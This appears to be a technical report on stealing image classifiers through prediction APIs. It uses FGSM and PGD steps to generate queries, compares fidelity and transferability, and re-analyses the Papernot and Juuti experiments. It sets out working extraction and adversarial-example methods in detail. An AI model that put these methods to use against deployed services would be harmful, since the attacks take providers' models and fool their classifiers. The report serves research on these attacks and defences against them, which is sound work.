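# FGSM and projected gradient descent as query generators in model stealing: query efficiency, fidelity and transferability

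## Copying a classifier through its answers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an image of a handwritten digit as one of the ten digits. Companies often keep their classifiers on their own servers and charge customers for each query. The customer sends an input and gets back an answer, but never sees the training data or the classifier's weights (the numbers set by training). Model stealing, also known as model extraction, means using those answers to train a copy. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this takes few queries for simple models. The researchers used Amazon's service to train a digit classifier with one layer of weights, then copied it with 650 queries. The copy matched the original on every input they tested.

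Deep neural networks have far more weights, and it is harder to choose queries for them. An attacker with a hundred pictures soon runs out, and querying every possible image is infeasible, since a 28-by-28 image with 256 shades of grey can take 256^784 forms. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried random noise in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, but the resulting copies failed to learn. Instead, they shifted each of their few pictures slightly in a direction computed from the partly trained copy, then queried the original classifier with the result. This shift is essentially the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a related method that takes many steps. Researchers devised both to fool classifiers and later used them to generate queries.

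### The setting

The *target model* is the classifier that the attacker can query through an interface but not inspect. The *substitute model* is the copy, which the attacker trains and therefore knows completely. The attacker starts with a small number of natural examples, called *seed inputs*. Papernot and colleagues used 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad, against a target that the online service MetaMind had trained from 50,000 uploaded images. The attacker has the target label the seeds, trains a first substitute on the labels, makes new inputs from the old ones, has the target label those too, and retrains. One such cycle is a *round*, and the number of inputs that the target labels over the whole attack is the *query budget*.

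In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank interfaces by how much they reveal, from *label-only access*, where the target returns only its top class, up to access to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. For simple models, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries with labels alone as with probabilities. The difference seems to be smaller for deep networks. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) trained substitutes on between 5 and 50 natural images per class, and probabilities raised agreement with the target by at most 3 percentage points. Probabilities helped more with fooling the target afterwards.

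Attackers also differ in what they know and what they want. Papernot and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the target's architecture, while Juuti and colleagues assume that the attacker does. Jagielski and colleagues separate theft, where the attacker wants a working classifier without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to help carry out a further attack on the original. A substitute that serves one purpose well may serve the other badly, so how we score it matters.

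### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Let f be the target, g the substitute, and y the true class of a test input x. This report uses the definitions in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate model stealing attacks. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which g(x) = y, and *fidelity*, or agreement, is the share for which g(x) = f(x).

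The last measure is *transferability*, the share of adversarial examples built on the substitute that also fool the target. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. If x′ is the changed version of x, a non-targeted example transfers when f(x′) ≠ f(x). A targeted example transfers only when f(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class chosen in advance.

Suppose an attacker perturbs ten test inputs to make the substitute assign each one a chosen wrong class, and succeeds on all ten.

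| Input | True class | Target | Substitute | Chosen wrong class | Target on the perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | fox | dog |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog | fox | dog |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog | cat | fox |
| 7 | fox | fox | fox | dog | fox |
| 8 | fox | fox | cat | dog | fox |
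| 9 | fox | dog | dog | cat | dog |
| 10 | cat | fox | fox | dog | fox |

The substitute is right on inputs 1 to 7, so its accuracy is 70%. It agrees with the target everywhere except on input 8, so its fidelity is 90%, and two of those nine agreements are copied mistakes. The perturbation changes the target's answer on inputs 2, 4 and 6, which makes 30%. Only on input 4 does the target give the chosen class, so targeted transferability is 10%. (Experimenters usually build the non-targeted examples separately; one set keeps the table short.)

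A thief might prefer another substitute, one that gave the true class on all ten inputs. Its accuracy would be 100% but its fidelity only 80%, because it would fail to copy the target's two errors. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect. But accuracy and fidelity can never differ by more than the target's error rate, because agreeing with the target is the same as being right on any input the target gets right. The largest possible difference is 20 percentage points in the table, and 2 points for a digit classifier with 98% accuracy, like those in the experiments of Juuti and colleagues. When the difference is at most 2 points, it hardly matters which of the two measures a paper reports.

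Neither number has a comparable link to transferability. The better of the two substitutes for the MetaMind classifier was only 81.20% accurate, which is poor for handwritten digits, but the target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on it. Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, trained models on a target's labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and found 93.4% agreement with the target on ordinary test images but 67.1% on adversarial versions of them. They built these adversarial examples against the target rather than the copies, so the lower figure does not measure transferability, but it shows how much agreement can drop a short distance from ordinary inputs.

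Fidelity scores can depend on the choice of test inputs. Juuti and colleagues ran an attack by Tramèr and colleagues on handwritten digits, starting from random points instead of natural images. Of the attacks they compared at that stage, it gave the best agreement on random inputs, but it scored 6.3% on real test digits. From here on, fidelity means agreement on ordinary inputs unless the text says otherwise.

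The other is whether the target's existing errors count towards transferability. Papernot and colleagues define transferability as the target's misclassification rate on the perturbed inputs. If we measure misclassification against the true classes, inputs 9 and 10 also count, and the 30% in the table becomes 50%. For a target as accurate as MetaMind's (about 95%), the choice can shift the result by at most about 5 points.

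### FGSM and PGD as attacks on a known model

Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The standard procedure for this, backpropagation, computes the loss gradient: how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It can just as well compute how fast the loss changes as each pixel of the input changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack:

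x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct class, θ is the network's weights, and J is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry per pixel, positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the loss is flat), and ε sets the size of the step. So FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

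The attack limits the L-infinity distance between the original and altered images, which is the largest change in any single pixel. A bound of ε therefore lets every pixel change at once by up to ε. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, an 8-bit image has steps of 1/255, so ε = 0.1 is about 25 shades of grey. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a large network's classification of a photograph with ε = 0.007, a change too small to see. On handwritten digits, where the pixels are nearly all black or white and people tolerate more distortion, they used ε = 0.25, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. Implementations also clip the result to the valid range, since a pixel cannot be brighter than white, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

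FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient because an L-infinity bound lets every pixel change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. In a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, the sum therefore rises most when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the sum grows by ε · m · n. For a digit image with 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the increase is 0.784, although each pixel contributes only 0.001 on average. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. FGSM gives the worst perturbation the bound allows for logistic regression, which is additive in this way, but only approximates it for deep networks.

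A targeted version replaces y with the chosen class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for t. Both versions take one backpropagation pass per image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), another review, recommends FGSM for tasks that need many examples, and generating queries is such a task.

One long step along a straight line can overshoot if the loss surface bends. PGD takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

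xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts steps and is unrelated to the chosen class, L is again the loss, and α is the length of one step. Π is projection, which returns the image to the allowed region around the original x whenever a step leaves it. Under an L-infinity bound, projection clips each pixel separately. For example, if a pixel starts at shade 100, the bound is 16 shades and each step is 6, three upward steps would take it to 118, and projection would bring it back to 116. FGSM is the special case of a single step of length ε from x. Iterated FGSM (I-FGSM), in the version that Juuti and colleagues use, divides ε into k steps of ε/k, which cannot leave the region and so need no projection.

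Mądry and colleagues start PGD from random points inside the region. Across 100,000 restarts on the same image, the final losses were close together, and they conjecture that no other gradient-based method will find perturbations that raise the loss much further. This is evidence that PGD is good at raising a model's loss when its gradients are available. Their experiments do not test whether the points it reaches are good queries for a different model.

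### The query step and the attack size

A model thief has the substitute's gradients but not the target's, and so runs FGSM or PGD on the substitute. The thief can do this at two stages of the attack, for a different reason at each.

During training, the attacker perturbs an input to create a new query. The size of this perturbation is the *query step* λ. The query is useful if the target's label for it improves the substitute, even if the image fools no model and looks unnatural. After training, the attacker perturbs a fresh image to create an adversarial example and tries it on the target. The size of this perturbation is the *attack size* ε. The adversarial example has to fool the target, and usually it also has to look unchanged to a person. The attack size bounds the total change to the image, whereas the query step bounds only one step. A later round may perturb an already perturbed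 image, so the total change can exceed λ.

Papernot and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 in most of their experiments and tried values of ε from 0.05 to 0.9. They found that adversarial examples transferred more often with a larger ε, and less often when λ was raised to 0.3. These findings seem to contradict each other if λ and ε are both read as "the perturbation size". The two are easy to confuse when they have the same value, as in the strongest attack on digits by Juuti and colleagues, where both are 64/255. The values also depend on the pixel scale, since a change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a change of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

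### What a query costs

Queries cost money. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues found a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries at Google and between $0.10 and $5 at BigML, a smaller service. At those rates, the 6,400 queries that Papernot and colleagues allow for would have cost $3.20 at Google's minimum. The 102,400 that Juuti and colleagues spend on one digit classifier would have cost about $51 at Google's minimum, or as much as $512 at BigML. These sums are small compared with the cost of building a good classifier, so price alone would not stop many thieves.

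The risk of detection is probably the tighter constraint. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, note that providers can monitor queries for signs of an attack, and Oliynyk and colleagues cite a monitor that can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries. Natural data is also scarce, and synthetic queries are for attackers who don't have enough unlabelled images of the right kind to send instead.

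So researchers count queries. Oliynyk and colleagues, who examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, think with good reason that the raw count is an imperfect measure of the effort an attack takes. The reported number is often a limit set by the experimenters, and the substitute may have stopped improving long before reaching it. The count also doesn't reflect how hard the target is to copy, so they suggest dividing it by the number of the target's weights or by the size of its training set. For example, Juuti and colleagues used somewhat over 100,000 queries in each of two attacks, but this was about 1.9 queries per training image of the target for digits and about 3.0 for traffic signs. The count also omits the work of training the substitute and searching for a suitable architecture and settings, and it is a poor guide to whether an attack is feasible. Most published experiments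 use up to 50,000 queries, while a survey of deployed systems that Oliynyk and colleagues cite found some with limits below 1,000 or even below 100, and many that outsiders cannot query at all.

These objections matter most when we compare numbers from different papers. If one study tests two ways of generating queries on the same target, with the same seeds and the same kind of answer, then the target's difficulty and the price per query are the same for both, and it is fair to compare them at an equal number of queries. Computing time may still differ. In the digit experiments of Juuti and colleagues, the original method of Papernot and colleagues took 4.5 minutes, and a version that first searched for better training settings took 26 minutes for the same number of queries.

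## New queries from one gradient-sign step

Papernot and colleagues called their method of generating queries *Jacobian-based dataset augmentation*. The Jacobian of a substitute model is the table of its derivatives. For a digit classifier, it has ten rows, one per class, and 784 columns, one per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the substitute's probability for that class changes as that pixel gets brighter. The method uses one row per image and keeps only the signs of its entries.

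The idea is that a classifier's output changes quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others, and that learning the quick changes takes more labelled examples. The attacker uses the half-trained substitute's derivatives in place of the target's. Papernot and colleagues want the substitute's decision boundaries, where the answer changes from one class to another, to lie close to the target's, using few queries. They stress that they are not trying to make the substitute as accurate as possible.

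### One round

Before the first round the attacker picks a type of network for the substitute. It is enough to know that the target classifies images, since that already suggests a convolutional network, the standard type for pictures. Once a first substitute has trained on the labelled seeds, the attacker takes each image x in the set, looks up the class c that the target gave it and computes

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ p_c(x))

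where p_c(x) is the probability that the substitute gives to class c, and λ is the query step. With λ = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.45 goes to 0.55 if brightening it raises that probability, and to 0.35 if brightening it lowers it. The old images stay in the set, so the substitute retrains on old and new together.

The class c is always the label the target assigns, even when that label is wrong. If the target labels a badly written 4 as a 9, the attacker moves that image along the substitute's derivative for class 9.

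The substitute's architecture affects how quickly it improves. Papernot and colleagues tried nine substitutes against a digit classifier they had trained themselves, starting each from 150 seeds. The one with the target's own architecture was the least accurate after two rounds, at 30.50%, but the most accurate after six, at 82.81%. An attacker who chose the most accurate substitute after two rounds would therefore have rejected the one that ended up best. The other eight finished between 68.99% and 79.19%.

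### Which way the step goes

The formula looks like FGSM. Juuti and colleagues rewrite it with the loss gradient and call the two identical. They are identical except for the sign, which is easy to miss. FGSM adds the sign of the gradient of the loss, while Papernot and colleagues add the sign of the gradient of a probability. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the labelled class:

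L = −log p_c

By the chain rule,

∇ₓL = −(1/p_c) · ∇ₓp_c

Since p_c is positive, each entry of the loss gradient has the opposite sign to the matching entry of the probability gradient. Therefore

x + λ · sign(∇ₓp_c) = x − λ · sign(∇ₓL)

Both steps change every pixel by λ, but in opposite directions. For a small enough λ, the step in the original paper makes the substitute more confident in the class that the target assigned, and the FGSM step makes it less confident. The original formula is therefore a targeted FGSM step toward the image's existing label.

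A substitute with two input features shows the difference. Its score is z = 2x₁ − x₂, and the logistic function converts this score into a probability for class A, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The substitute answers A when z is positive and B when z is negative, so its decision boundary is the line z = 0. Suppose the target has labelled the input (0.6, 0.5) as A, and λ = 0.1. The score rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so an FGSM step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.1 each. This lowers z by 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3.

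| Steps taken | Input | Score z | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| One FGSM step | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Two FGSM steps | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Three FGSM steps | (0.3, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| One step with the opposite sign | (0.7, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The third FGSM step crosses the substitute's boundary. Steps with the opposite sign would go deeper into A and never reach the boundary.

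Suppose the target labels the point (0.3, 0.8) as B. The next FGSM step from there lowers the probability of B, so it goes back to (0.4, 0.7). A step with the opposite sign would go on to (0.2, 0.9), where z = −0.5. So FGSM steps turn round once the target's answer changes, and they tend to stay near the place where it does. Steps with the opposite sign carry points away from it on either side. (The example holds the substitute fixed. In an actual attack it changes after every round, and the signs can change with it.)

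Juuti and colleagues themselves say, in describing adversarial examples, that a step in the positive direction of the loss gradient makes the original class less likely. If their experiments follow their formula, the method they tested under Papernot's name takes the opposite step from the one in Papernot's paper. Results published under the same method name may therefore come from different queries.

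Published code follows the original formula. Papernot and Goodfellow helped write CleverHans, a software library that *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* describes as a source of reference implementations. Its tutorial on this attack, cleverhans-lab's *mnist_blackbox.py*, differentiates the substitute's ten class probabilities rather than the loss, and uses a constant λ of +0.1. Wang and Ding's *Adversarial Box*, an independent PyTorch implementation, computes each new input by adding λ times the sign of the derivative of the assigned class's score to the old input. The FGSM implementation in the same file adds the sign of the loss gradient instead. Wang and Ding may have been unsure about the sign in the augmentation step, since they marked that line with a comment of three question marks.

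If that score is taken before the network converts scores into probabilities, the two steps are no longer exact opposites. Brightening a pixel can raise the score of class c but lower its probability, if it raises another class's score by more. The signs are probably still opposite for most pixels, but the equation above holds only for probabilities.

The stated reason for the method doesn't settle which sign is better, because the output changes quickly along the same line in either direction. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) subtract the step instead of adding it for support vector machines, classifiers that here separate the classes with flat boundaries. They explain that a small λ then finds points near the decision boundary. FGSM steps on a deep network also find points near the boundary.

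### How the queries multiply

Each image in the set yields one new image per round, so the set doubles. Starting from n seeds, it holds n · 2^ρ images after ρ rounds. If the attacker stores the labels, the target labels each image only once, so the query count is also n · 2^ρ. A hundred seeds lead to 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. The last round accounts for half of the queries.

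Larger images make this worse, because Papernot and colleagues use more seeds for them. For traffic signs, whose images have 3,072 values instead of 784, they started two substitutes from 1,000 seeds. Six rounds then take 64,000 queries by the formula.

Implementations can depart from the formula in ways that change the query count. The cleverhans-lab program takes the true labels of the 150 seeds from the dataset and, in each round, sends the target only the new half of the set. Wang and Ding's program resends the whole set each round, which doubles the number of queries and gives the substitute no new information if the target answers consistently. Both programs default to six augmentations but perform only five, because they skip the one after the last training round, so the 150 seeds grow to 4,800 images instead of 9,600. The first program therefore makes 4,650 queries and the second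 makes 9,300, although both train their substitutes on sets of the same size.

The set also contains every intermediate version of each image. After six rounds, each seed has 64 versions, including the seed itself, six that moved once, fifteen that moved twice, twenty that moved three times, and one that moved in every round. With λ = 0.1, a pixel in that last version can differ from its starting value by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Ten rounds can change a pixel from black to white.

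### The MetaMind experiment

The best-known test of the method is the attack by Papernot and colleagues on MetaMind's digit classifier. They had uploaded images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and after 36 hours MetaMind returned a classifier. They did not know its architecture or how it was trained, and its interface gave them only labels.

They attacked it with two sets of seeds. One was 150 images from the MNIST test set, which were not used to train the target but closely resemble the training images because both come from the same collection. The other was the 100 digits drawn on a trackpad, which come from outside that collection, so an attack that succeeds with them does not depend on this resemblance. Both attacks used λ = 0.1 and ran for six rounds, each of which trained the substitute from scratch for ten epochs. The table gives the substitute's accuracy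 on the remaining MNIST test images and the size of its training set, calculated as n · 2^ρ.

| Round | Images, MNIST seeds | Accuracy | Images, trackpad seeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
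| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

With MNIST seeds, the substitute had almost stopped improving by round 4, and the next 7,200 queries added less than one percentage point of accuracy. With trackpad seeds, the substitute was still improving at the end, but with 6,400 images it was less accurate than the MNIST-seeded one had been with 1,200. Good seeds improved accuracy far more here than extra rounds did. This makes sense because all the queries are altered copies of the seeds, and small changes to a hundred digits in one person's handwriting will not cover the ways other people write.

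Papernot and colleagues do not report the fidelity of these substitutes. Fidelity can differ from accuracy by at most the target's error rate, about 5 points, so the better substitute's fidelity must have been roughly between 76% and 86%.

They then applied FGSM to the 10,000 MNIST test images, using each finished substitute in turn. At an attack size of ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. This 5.5-point gap is smaller than the 14.2-point gap in accuracy, so the poorer seeds reduced transferability much less than accuracy. However, the attacker had little control over which wrong digit the target returned. As ε grew, the target classified more and more of the altered images as 4 or 8, and at ε = 0.25 it classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. Because the attacks were non-targeted, these results provide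 little evidence about whether an attacker could have obtained a particular wrong digit.

The experiment shows that a few thousand labels from an unknown deep network were enough to build a substitute that can be used to fool it, even when the seeds came from outside its dataset. It is weaker evidence that the gradient step was responsible. Papernot and colleagues compare the method with their failed attempt to use Gaussian noise, apparently images made entirely of random pixel values, for which they give no figures. They say the noise failed because it does not represent the kind of input the target was built to classify. But an image a few small steps from a real digit still looks something like a digit, whatever the direction of the steps, so adding random changes of size λ to the same seeds would be a fairer test of the gradient.

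### Sampling the set and reversing the step

The doubling is wasteful if the substitute stops improving after a few rounds, and Papernot and colleagues added two refinements. One limits the number of new queries per round. The first σ rounds run as before. After that, the attacker picks κ images at random from the set and perturbs only those, so the set grows by κ per round and no longer doubles. The total becomes

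n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

With 100 seeds, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ten rounds, the total is 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries, compared with 102,400 for the original method.

They make the random choice by reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items from a list in a single pass. The first 400 images fill 400 places. The 401st then gets a place with probability 400/401, replacing one of the others at random, the 402nd gets one with probability 400/402, and so on. Every image in a set of N ends up with the same chance of selection, 400/N, which is one in two in round 4 and one in eight by round 10. Reservoir sampling is meant for lists of unknown length, but an attacker knows the length of this one, so any other fair draw of 400 would work as well.

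The other refinement reverses the step from time to time. In round ρ, counting from zero, the step is

λ_ρ = λ · (−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋

where ⌊ρ/τ⌋ is ρ/τ rounded down. With τ = 3 and λ = 0.1, the step is +0.1 in rounds 0 to 2, −0.1 in rounds 3 to 5, and +0.1 again in rounds 6 to 8. Papernot and colleagues suggest setting τ to the number of rounds after which augmentation stops helping. They also tried shrinking the step over time, which made no substantial difference.

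To test the refinements, they trained deep-network substitutes from 100 MNIST seeds against five kinds of digit classifier: a deep network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the labels of the most similar training images. The figures are percentage fidelity on the MNIST test set.

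| Target | Original method | Reversing step | Reversing step and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 78.01 | 89.28 | 82.90 |
| Logistic regression | 82.17 | 89.16 | 83.33 |
| Support vector machine | 79.68 | 83.79 | 77.22 |
| Decision tree | 62.75 | 61.10 | 48.62 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.83 | 85.67 | 82.46 |

Against the deep network, reversing the step raised fidelity by 11 points without any extra queries. Sampling then lowered fidelity by about 6 points but cut the number of queries to less than a tenth. (These substitutes are from round 9, when the formulas give 51,200 images for the full set and 3,200 for the sampled one. The figures of 102,400 and 3,600 are for round 10.) Papernot and colleagues' conclusion that the two refinements together still beat the original method holds for three targets in the table. The combination did slightly worse than the original against the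 support vector machine and much worse against the decision tree.

The table has no column for sampling with a constant step, so it does not show how much sampling alone worsens the results. It also doesn't show whether sampling is better than stopping the original method after five rounds, which also takes 3,200 queries. Against MetaMind, the substitute with MNIST seeds had already levelled off at 2,400 images. If the same happened here, most of the original method's 51,200 queries did not improve the substitute, and a comparison with that number overstates the saving.

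Papernot and colleagues attribute the benefit of reversing the step to clipping. After several rounds in one direction, many pixels reach black or white, where clipping stops them, and the new images differ less and less from the old ones. A step the other way moves those pixels back into the range. The derivation above suggests another explanation. The original formula with a negative λ is the FGSM step, so in three of the nine rounds the attacker was moving images towards the decision boundary, and those rounds may have produced the more useful queries. A run with a constant negative step would help distinguish the two explanations, because pixels would still accumulate at black and white but every step would move images towards the boundary.

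## Iterated, projected and targeted steps

An attacker who generates queries with I-FGSM or PGD instead of FGSM needs more computing time but no more queries, because the gradients come from the substitute model and the target model labels only the final image. With 11 steps per image, the 102,300 synthetic queries of a ten-round digit attack take about 1.1 million gradient computations, compared with 102,300 for FGSM.

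### The update rules

Let L(x, c) be the substitute's loss on input x for class c, and f(x) the label that the target gave x. The rules below use the FGSM sign, which lowers the substitute's confidence in that label. I-FGSM starts at x⁰ = x and takes m steps:

xʲ⁺¹ = xʲ + (λ/m) · sign(∇ₓ L(xʲ, f(x)))

The attacker sends xᵐ to the target. PGD has a separate step length α and adds a projection:

xʲ⁺¹ = Π( xʲ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xʲ, f(x))) )

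Here λ bounds the total change from an image to its query, so the projection matters only when α exceeds λ/m. PGD can also start at a random point in the allowed box, x⁰ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits the iterative method to Kurakin and colleagues, who published it as an attack in 2016.

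The label f(x) stays fixed through all the steps used to make a single query, because the attacker sends the image to the target only after the last step. The image therefore keeps moving away from its first label even after it crosses the target's boundary. FGSM steps in successive rounds reverse direction after the crossing, because the target relabels the image each round.

### When the extra steps change nothing

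The two-feature substitute from the previous section has score z = 2x₁ − x₂, and the target has labelled the input (0.6, 0.5) A. Each small step is 0.1, and λ is 0.2, so the allowed box runs from 0.4 to 0.8 in x₁ and from 0.3 to 0.7 in x₂.

| Steps taken | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD | PGD, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.35) |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.65, 0.45) |
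| 2 | – | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| 3 | – | – | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.45, 0.65) |
| 4 | – | – | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.7) |

All four end at the same corner of the box. PGD reaches that corner after two steps and stays there, because the third step would take it to (0.3, 0.8) and the projection returns it to (0.4, 0.7).

The same holds for any number of pixels as long as the gradient's signs stay constant along the path. If s is the list of signs, I-FGSM adds (λ/m) · s m times, which totals λ · s, the same as the FGSM step. PGD moves each pixel by α per step until the pixel reaches the limit. From a random start, a pixel may have to cross the whole box, so PGD can need up to 2λ/α steps (rounded up), but it ends at the same corner.

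The signs can change if the network's scores bend along the path. With three or more classes they can change even if the scores are straight lines. For the usual loss, with pᵢ the probability and zᵢ the score of class i, and c the labelled class,

∇ₓL = Σᵢ pᵢ · ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_c)

With two classes, only one term of the sum is nonzero, and its factor pᵢ is positive, so pᵢ cannot affect the signs. With more classes, the probabilities can affect the signs. Suppose the label is A, and brightening a certain pixel raises B's score relative to A's at a rate of 2 but lowers C's at a rate of 3. If B and C both start with probability 0.1, the entry for this pixel is 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1, and FGSM darkens the pixel. If the first small step raises B's probability to 0.3 and leaves C's at 0.1, the entry becomes +0.3, and I-FGSM brightens the pixel at its second step. FGSM changes every pixel by either −λ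 or +λ, whereas I-FGSM with 11 steps can change a pixel by any of 12 evenly spaced amounts from −λ to +λ.

Gradient signs do change in trained digit networks. Juuti and colleagues built non-targeted adversarial examples on the same kind of substitute, with the same attack size of 64/255. FGSM examples fooled the target 24.4% of the time and 11-step I-FGSM examples 57.4%. If the signs had stayed constant, both methods would have produced the same images and the same percentages.

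### Overlapping queries

Repeated non-targeted steps can produce the same query many times. Jacobian-based augmentation perturbs the old images again in every round, so if retraining has hardly changed the substitute, the target labels nearly the same query twice.

If the substitute doesn't change and the labels are constant, all versions of a seed that have moved the same number of times are identical, so only seven of its 64 versions are distinct after six rounds. In the two-feature example with λ = 0.1, only four are distinct, because the step from the point that the target labels B leads back to a point already in the set. An attacker who stores the labels can skip exact duplicates, but a real substitute changes slightly between rounds and produces near-duplicates, each of which requires its own query.

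Juuti and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small network with two input features and three classes. They ran non-targeted FGSM for six consecutive steps, and it produced no new points after the first. The same effect may appear in their digit attacks, where agreement with the target on random inputs stopped rising after the sixth round, at 6,400 queries, under every training setting they tried. They suspect that the limits of FGSM caused this plateau, but they did not count near-duplicates.

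They suggest iteration as a partial remedy, since I-FGSM can move different pixels by different amounts. But I-FGSM always gives the same result for the same image and substitute, so on its own it leaves the count at seven out of 64. Avoiding repeats requires some randomness. A random start would work, except where the paths all end in the same corner, as in the table above. Juuti and colleagues did not test PGD with a random start as a query generator, and the update rules in the later comparisons below don't include a random start either.

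### Aiming at a random class

The remedy that Juuti and colleagues did test is to aim each query at a randomly chosen wrong class t. The one-step version is

x_new = x − λ · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

and the iterated version takes m steps of λ/m, all toward the same t. Non-targeted steps tend to head for whichever class is closest, while a random target also sends queries toward classes further away. With ten classes an image has up to nine directions to move in, so an unchanged substitute no longer implies the same query. With two classes there is only one wrong class, and the targeted and non-targeted steps are identical.

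Random targets also let an attacker make several new images from each old one. Juuti and colleagues call the factor by which the set grows each round the *expansion factor*, E, so n seeds grow to n · Eᴿ images after R rounds. For non-targeted steps, E is 2. For targeted steps, it can be as high as the number of classes, since the set keeps the old image and can add one new image for each wrong class. Juuti and colleagues used E = 4 in their tests, adding three new images per old one.

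### Four kinds of gradient query on two datasets

Juuti and colleagues compared single with multiple steps, and non-targeted with random-target steps, on MNIST digits and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They started with 10 seeds per class (100 for MNIST and 430 for GTSRB), and the target model returned only labels. The query step size was 25.5/255, the same as Papernot and colleagues used. Before each attack, they chose the substitute's learning rate and training time by cross-validation on the seeds.

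Two of their measures differ slightly from the definitions used so far. For fidelity, they compute an F-score (which accounts for both false positives and false negatives) for each class, taking the target's answers as correct, and average over classes so that rare signs count as much as common ones. They measure transferability with adversarial examples made from the seed images, which the substitute has already trained on, instead of from fresh images. They make these examples using I-FGSM with an attack size of 64/255.

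The digit attacks used 102,400 queries. For traffic signs, the paper prints both 110,800 and 110,880, but doubling 430 seeds eight times gives 110,080. All values in the table are percentages. Those in the I-FGSM and random-target rows are the first row's values plus the differences printed in the paper.

| Queries | Digits: fidelity | Digits: targeted | Digits: non-targeted | Signs: fidelity | Signs: targeted | Signs: non-targeted |
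|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, non-targeted | 96.0 | 28.3 | 77.0 | 39.6 | 59.3 | 100 |
| I-FGSM, non-targeted | 95.9 | 27.7 | 68.4 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 100 |
| FGSM, random target | 96.8 | 32.9 | 76.2 or 77.8 | 26.1 | 59.5 | 100 |
| I-FGSM, random target | 96.7 | 32.6 | 82.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 | 100 |

(One cell has two values because the paper prints its difference, 0.8 points, without a plus or minus sign. The difference behind the 32.6 also lacks a sign, but the text gives an average gain of 4.5 points for the two random-target methods, which works only if it is positive.)

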